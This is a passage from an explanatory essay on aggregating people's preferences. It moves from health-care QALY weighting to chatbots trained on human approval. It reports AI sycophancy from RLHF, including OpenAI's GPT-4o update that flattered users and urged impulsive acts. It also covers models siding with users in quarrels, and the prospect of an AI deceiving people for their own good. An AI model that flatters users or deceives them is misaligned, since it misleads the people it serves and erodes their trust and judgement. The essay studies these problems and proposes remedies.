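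NICE chose the new weights of 1.2 and 1.7 to keep the change cost-neutral, rather than deriving them from a survey of what the public wants. A 2009 rule had given extra weight to medicines that extended life by at least three months for patients who would otherwise live less than two years. NICE set the new weights so that, applied to past decisions, they would add about as much weight in total as the old rule, which meant that some patients could gain only if others lost.

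The new weights favour people whose illnesses are severe but not immediately fatal. Some patients near the end of life lost priority, particularly older people with cancer, who may have fewer than 18 QALYs left to lose and may not lose 95% of them. In 2024 NICE gave a weight of 1.2 to trastuzumab deruxtecan, a medicine for a form of advanced breast cancer, and did not recommend it. Charities argued that the old rule would have treated these patients more generously.

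Other losers are harder to identify, because they could be any patients whose operations are later or whose nurses have less time. In 2015 Karl Claxton and his colleagues at the University of York estimated that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If so, when £3 million is spent on a medicine at £30,000 per QALY, the medicine gains 100 QALYs and other patients lose about 230. If a weight of 1.7 lets NICE pay £51,000 per QALY, the same 100 QALYs cost £5.1 million, and other patients lose about 390.

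The change has some public support. Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes surveyed 4,118 adults in Great Britain for a study published in 2013. Respondents supported giving priority to severe illness but not a special premium for patients at the end of life. The survey doesn't show that a severely ill person's QALY should count for 1.7 rather than 1.3, or that people would accept the loss to other patients if they knew how large it was.

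### Averaging what people value

A 2026 study on heart transplants averages the values of different stakeholders into one objective, which a system can maximise. This is attractive because nobody has to decide whose view of a fair allocation is correct.

Suppose two patients need the only available heart. One will die this week without it, while the other can wait but would live much longer with it. If doctors give urgency 30% of the weight and patients give it 80%, averaging the two groups equally gives it 55%. The urgent patient might then get the heart, although the doctors would have chosen the other patient. If the study had included twice as many doctors as patients and counted everyone equally, the weight on urgency would fall to about 47%, and the decision might change. Someone must still decide who the stakeholders are and how much each group counts.

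Averaging stakeholders' views also lets the system trade off every value against other values. A stakeholder who thinks that disability must never count against a patient wants a constraint. If the system averages this view with those of people who disagree, disability may still count against patients, only less.

### Improvement by whose measure

If the figures are accurate, no added criterion can increase total QALYs, because a QALY maximiser has already chosen the option with the most. A criterion that did increase the total would have to correct a mistake in the figures, as the commissioners' judgement in Oregon may have done. We could test whether a criterion increases the total by ranking treatments with and without it, paying for treatments according to each ranking in otherwise similar regions, and measuring the patients' health some years later. Oregon never did this, and it changed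 the ranking, the number of people insured and the way it paid doctors at about the same time, so we can't separate the effects of these changes.

Severity weights are meant to be an improvement even if they lower total QALYs, so we need another measure to judge them by. We can't use weighted QALYs, because that would assume the weights are correct. We could record how much the most severely ill patients gain and how much everyone else loses, and show both figures to people who do not know which group they will be in. If most of them still preferred the weights, that would be good evidence that the weights are an improvement by the public's standards.

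But in Oregon, the federal government objected to the public's measure. A disabled person whose treatment ranks lower because other people have a low opinion of her life can still object if a large majority approves of the ranking, and surveying more people would not resolve her objection.

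## Evidence from AI trained on human approval

Health officials calculate their totals from surveys and medical trials. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT often use a more direct measure. They ask people which answers they like and train the system to produce similar ones. This training raises a score that combines many people's judgements, so we can see what happens when a machine gets good at raising such a score, though nobody built these systems to maximise everyone's satisfaction.

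### From many ratings to one reward

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns from a vast number of examples to predict text. Developers then usually adjust the model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the method mathematically.

Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer works out a score, or *reward*, for each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. In the most widely used version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

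1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

where *r* is the reward. If raters are evenly split, the two answers get the same reward. If 60% prefer A, its reward is about 0.41 higher. The developer then trains the model to give answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

Like a sum of satisfaction, the reward combines many people's judgements into one number that doesn't show who preferred what. But it can favour a different answer from the one with the highest total satisfaction. Suppose 60 raters think answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of satisfaction, 40 think B is better by 5 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. A gets the higher reward, although B would give the raters 140 more units in total. Raters also usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and people who never see the answer have no say, even if it affects them.

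Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. Suppose a user says something false, and the model originally agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the formula used by Shapira and colleagues gives these results:

| Strength of training | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
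| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

If a few flattering answers score extremely well, strong training can make the model agree more often even when corrections get higher rewards on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards for agreeing and correcting often differed, and that these differences changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Real raters seem to like agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users *sycophancy*.

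### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written guidelines and popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together had weakened the main reward that was limiting flattery.

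For example, suppose an honest answer scores 2 points more than a flattering one on the main reward, but the flattering answer scores 3 points more on user approval. If user approval has half the weight of the main reward, the honest answer wins by half a point, but if the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1 point.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had probably helped to cause the flattery, and it also made the update look successful.

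OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings are good, which would make honesty a constraint on what it releases.

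### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured flattery in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

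The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a post's writer, whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received support with people who received criticism.

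| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. The style of the reply and the label made no significant difference to people's judgements of the dispute, so telling users that advice comes from an AI may not protect them.

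Yet people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the supportive chatbot again. Many described it as objective or fair. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also asked people immediately afterwards what they would do, but did not check whether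 they made up with anyone.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies usually rely on behaviour instead of ratings. In 2023 Twitter, now X, chose posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 users about the first ten posts Twitter's system had selected for them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

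Overall, users liked the posts the system selected only slightly more than the most recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much the answers typically varied). They liked its political posts less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The selected posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading the political posts, people felt worse about the other side. Twitter's own tests had shown that the system made people spend more time on the site, so a company that measured satisfaction by time spent would have concluded that users were more satisfied.

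The researchers then reordered the posts, about twenty for each user, so that the ones people said they wanted came first. This reduced anger and increased happiness. It also reduced political hostility, but almost entirely by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated wishes were a better guide than their clicks to what they valued, but following those wishes could leave them hearing mostly from people who agreed with them.

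The reordering was a simulation with very few posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected. Milli and colleagues also mention a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that ranking systems had no significant effect on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months. The changes in feeling they measured after single posts may not last.

### A bad measure or a bad objective

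A defender of maximising aggregate satisfaction can say that these systems failed because they maximised something else. Suppose Ann asks a chatbot about a quarrel with Ben. A flattering answer gives her 2 units of satisfaction today, but she doesn't apologise. The friendship later ends, and she loses 3 units and Ben loses 4. Her rating reflects only the gain of 2, while total satisfaction falls by 5. A satisfaction maximiser that could foresee this would tell Ann to apologise.

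This explains most of the evidence well. Thumbs-up ratings don't capture later effects or effects on other people, and clicks don't always match what people want on reflection. Shapira and colleagues similarly trace the problem to the reward, since training can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. None of these studies tested a machine that maximised everyone's satisfaction, so they can't show that such a machine would behave badly.

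But a better measure might produce a different kind of dishonesty. In *Position*, a paper arguing against training AI on aggregated preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that false beliefs sometimes help people. For example, a patient who is too optimistic about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it. A machine that learned only from results could therefore learn to deceive people for their own good.

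Subtracting points for dishonesty would not fully prevent this, because a fixed penalty, like the landlady's penalty for violating Cara's right, is outweighed when the benefit is large enough. Kazeev and Phan conclude that honesty has to be a constraint. The machine may choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as a tactful doctor would, but it may not say anything it represents as false.

The utilitarian case for firm rules also applies to chatbots, because a chatbot with millions of users could hardly keep a policy of lying secret. But evidence about flattering chatbots doesn't show whether a helpful lie would be wrong if nobody found out.

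### Negotiated standards and fixed limits

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that AI should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether one user's or everybody's combined. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between situations. Using a single score also means assuming that people can trade all their values against one another. When developers combine ratings, they often mistake a judgement about one standard, such as politeness, for a judgement about which answer is better overall.

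"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. A chatbot that gives advice about quarrels might have to mention how the other person may see things, which the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to do. When Ann asks for advice about a quarrel with Ben, he can't rate the reply, but he could have a say in the standard.

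Kazeev and Phan worry that people might negotiate bad standards. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. They would instead make *competence* the AI's objective, meaning that it should solve the user's actual problem, and require it to be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Local customs and reasonable differences in values could shape its answers within those limits.

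As in the landlady's case, this is maximising under constraints, but a chatbot can usually decline to answer, which she may not be able to do. Declining breaks none of the three constraints. The exception is a law that requires the chatbot to state a falsehood, and Kazeev and Phan say that the developer must then obey or leave the market. They also accept that complete honesty is unrealistic, because people would abandon an assistant that refused to help with a sales pitch. A chatbot may write the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

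One drawback of replacing satisfaction with competence is that the user's goal determines what counts as success. Competent advice will help Ben too if Ann wants to repair their friendship, but if she wants to make him look foolish, it may harm him without being false or illegal. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, so they don't intend their three constraints to be enough on their own. They argue for their design but don't test it.

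Developers' documents mix several kinds of criteria. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character it wants them to have and asks them to use judgement in weighing most considerations. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. Honesty is not one of these limits, but the requirement to be honest is nearly as strict. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, contain some rules that users cannot override and many defaults that they can change.

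Writing a standard down does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. But agreement with the Model Spec was one of several things OpenAI rewarded in training, so users' approval could outweigh it. OpenAI also had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release.

Researchers have tested some narrower additions. Milli and colleagues simulated breaking ties between posts that a user wanted equally by choosing the less politically hostile one, a small example of lexical priority. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more from their own side. They also report an experiment by other researchers in which ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts.

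Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest change to training that would stop a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing. In the earlier example, a penalty of about 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias, but the model would still agree with false beliefs 30% of the time, as it did before. Someone would also have to identify the false beliefs by a standard other than users' approval.

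### Whose approval counts

Letting a machine learn from everybody, which may seem fairer than letting its designers choose its values, still leaves the designers with choices to make. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view for a machine to learn. Designers first have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change what the machine does.

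Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They may prefer to arrive sooner, while everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. Even a single passenger's preferences can be hard to measure. If an environmentalist drives fast, the car will learn to speed by copying her driving, but to slow down by asking how she thinks she should drive. Milli and colleagues found a similar gap between what people did on Twitter and what they said they wanted.

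Combining views is difficult when people hold values they refuse to trade off. If one person thinks we must never allow heavy pollution and another thinks we must never restrict driving, we can't give both values infinite weight. Designers could cap the weight of every value, but that would misrepresent what both people believe.

A developer might also match the public's views on average and still misrepresent almost everyone. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but correctly predicts that half of the whole population prefers A. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, a single default personality "can't capture every preference".

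Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because it would first need a group of people to consult and a method for consulting them. Baum compares this to voting rights, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to grant them.

A designer who programs a machine to maximise total satisfaction avoids asking people for their moral views, but still has to decide whose satisfaction counts. Baum describes robots that manage farm animals. Robots that learn only from humans may continue to treat the animals cruelly, or become crueller if they copy the managers instead of the more sympathetic farmhands. If the animals' satisfaction also counts, the robots might find kinder methods, or even conclude that they should free the animals.
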